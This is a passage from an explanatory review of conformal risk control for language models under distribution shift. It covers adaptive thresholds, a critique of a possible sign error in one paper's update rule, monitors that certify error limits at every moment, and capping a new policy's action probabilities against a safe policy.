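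The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the system outputs everything and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the system outputs nothing and always misses, so the level falls. With the settings above, the average error rate after T cases is therefore within 91/T of the target, whatever the sequence of cases. That is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000.

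However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A system that returned every possible answer for nine of every ten cases and no answer for the tenth would also have an error rate of 10%. Using the rule also requires knowing after every case whether the system was right, so it can't help when labels take two years to arrive, as in the lung cancer study.

Opoku and Banahene combined the rule with weights that favour past prompts similar to the current one. They prove that the long-run bound is the same for any weights, so good average coverage is not evidence that the weights help. It is fairer to compare errors just after a shift, among methods with equally cautious thresholds. On simulated data and real language model outputs, the weighted method's error rate was within 0.55 percentage points of that of the simple adaptive rule with a suitable window of recent cases. Its one advantage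 was that it performed like a middling choice of window without anyone having to choose one. Another method, which combines several step sizes, did as well or better in most settings.

### A test on later and harder data

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive thresholds for language models that extract names, fill in data fields or answer questions. The system withholds an answer if its confidence is below a threshold, and there is a limit on the average error among released answers. The table shows how often each method's error exceeded the limit.

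| Data after calibration | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Last 40% of the same dataset | 15 of 25 settings | 1 of 25 settings |
| Same dataset with difficult examples up to three times as common | up to 56% of settings | under 12% of settings |
| A different, harder dataset | 14 of 16 runs | 14 of 16 runs |

The first test splits each dataset by the order of its examples, although Kotte calls it temporal. That order matches publication dates in one collection of news articles, and source documents or subjects in other datasets.

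In the third test, the limit was 10% and the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data. A simple calculation shows how much any method must withhold. Let μ be the average error if the system answers everything, and p the share it releases. The released answers contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most 1−p. So μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, and the share withheld satisfies

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

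For the 16 runs, the minimum share of answers withheld is between 33% and 82%. A system can reach this minimum only if every answer it withholds is completely wrong, and real confidence scores aren't accurate enough for that. In the easy/hard example, the formula gives a minimum of 7%, but a system that knows only whether a case is easy or hard must withhold 30%.

The adaptive method met the limit in only two runs, by withholding every answer. In 10 of the 14 runs that broke the limit, it withheld too few answers, at most a third. With the smallest model on social-media text, it released 99% of answers and had an error rate of 53%.

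A likely explanation is that the update has the wrong sign. Under the printed rule, an error lowers the confidence threshold, so the system releases more answers after mistakes and fewer after successes. This would drive it towards releasing everything or nothing, which fits most of the runs. A correct rule would not keep withholding everything, because a long period without errors would lower the threshold. If the experiments used the printed rule, they provide little evidence about adaptive conformal inference, and the single failure in the first test may partly reflect answers the system withheld.

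Kotte identifies a problem that would remain even if the sign were corrected. The update counts a withheld answer as having no error, so it controls errors as a share of all cases, including those where the answer is withheld. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, regardless of its confidence. With a 10% target, a correct rule would release about 20% of the answers, and half of those would be wrong.

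### Limits that hold at every moment

Kotte also tested a monitor that learns whether every answer was right, including those it withheld. It releases answers only while a running test supports the limit. It had no violations in the 16 runs, and on easier data it released between 65% and 97% of answers. Kotte's claim that the control holds under arbitrary shift can't be literally true, because if conditions change with the first released answer and that answer is wrong, the error rate among released answers is 100%. Any guarantee of this kind must assume some limit on how conditions can change.

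*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) states such limits. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check, such as a check of drug doses. The hospital keeps updating its language model, so calibration data soon become outdated. Keeping the long-run average failure rate within 5% isn't enough, because an early cluster of failures would break the contract.

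The method runs a betting test, like those used to detect a shift, for each of 15 confidence thresholds. The bets are that the answers the system would release at that threshold pass the check often enough, and the method certifies the threshold if the winnings are large enough. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing if there is none.

With high probability, the following limit then holds at every moment at once:

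error rate among N released answers ≤ α + drift + a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

The drift term allows for changes since certification. The proof assumes that the developer has set this term large enough to cover them, and that answers with higher confidence are at least as likely to pass the check as those with lower confidence.

The margin weakens the guarantee most when few answers have been released, which is when the hospital most wants it. The proof leaves its constants unspecified, but if the main one were 1 and the tolerated chance of failure were 5%, the margin would be about 22 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.3 points after 10,000. The procedure also starts slowly. Under the paper's betting formula, with a 5% limit and the same tolerated chance of failure, a threshold needs about 2,240 consecutive answers that pass the check before it is certified.

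Khosravi and Huo report that, of ten methods tested on eight medical, legal, financial and scientific benchmarks and under 16 deliberately difficult shifts, only theirs always stayed within the limit while still operating. The method makes sense mainly when the check finishes too late to determine whether an answer is released. If the result were available earlier, the hospital could block every answer that fails. In either case, the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the check doesn't test for.

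Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about the shift, but it guarantees its error rate only as a long-run average. Selective acting limits the error rate at each moment, but it requires assumptions about drift and a check on every answer, including those it withholds.

### When the new policy causes the shift

Sometimes the developer causes the shift by replacing a cautious policy with a more ambitious one. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the developer knows the weights in this case. They are ratios of the two policies' probabilities, so they don't need to be estimated if both sets of probabilities are available.

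Suppose the safe policy takes a cautious action 90% of the time and a bold one 10%, while the new policy takes the cautious action 20% of the time and the bold one 80%. The cautious action breaks a safety rule in 1% of cases and the bold one in 20%. The violation rate is 2.9% under the safe policy and would be 16.2% under the new one.

The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a 10% limit on violations, the right value here is β = 1.8. The system can apply the cap by drawing actions from the new policy, keeping every cautious one and 22.5% of the bold ones, and drawing again after each rejection. It then takes the bold action 47% of the time, and the violation rate is exactly 10%.

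The developer must choose β using a finite record of the safe policy's actions and violations. Picking the boldest policy with an acceptable estimated risk would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore start near the safe policy, raise β step by step, and stop before the conservatively adjusted weighted risk exceeds the limit. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply because it requires the violation rate to rise steadily with β, and here it may not. Their extension instead requires that the outcome change smoothly and depend little on any single calibration example.

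The cap also handles missing cases better than ordinary weighting does. If the safe policy never takes some action, the cap on that action is β times zero, so the new system never takes it either. By contrast, cases that a generator never produces still occur in deployment.

Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on medical question answering, on choosing which data to label, and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule design task, a moderate limit on risk could even improve the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

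The guarantee assumes that actions have the same consequences as before and that the system meets the same kinds of situation. This is plausible for a laboratory test of a molecule, but less so for a chatbot whose users change their questions once they notice that it has become more willing to answer. The policies' probabilities contain no information about that change.
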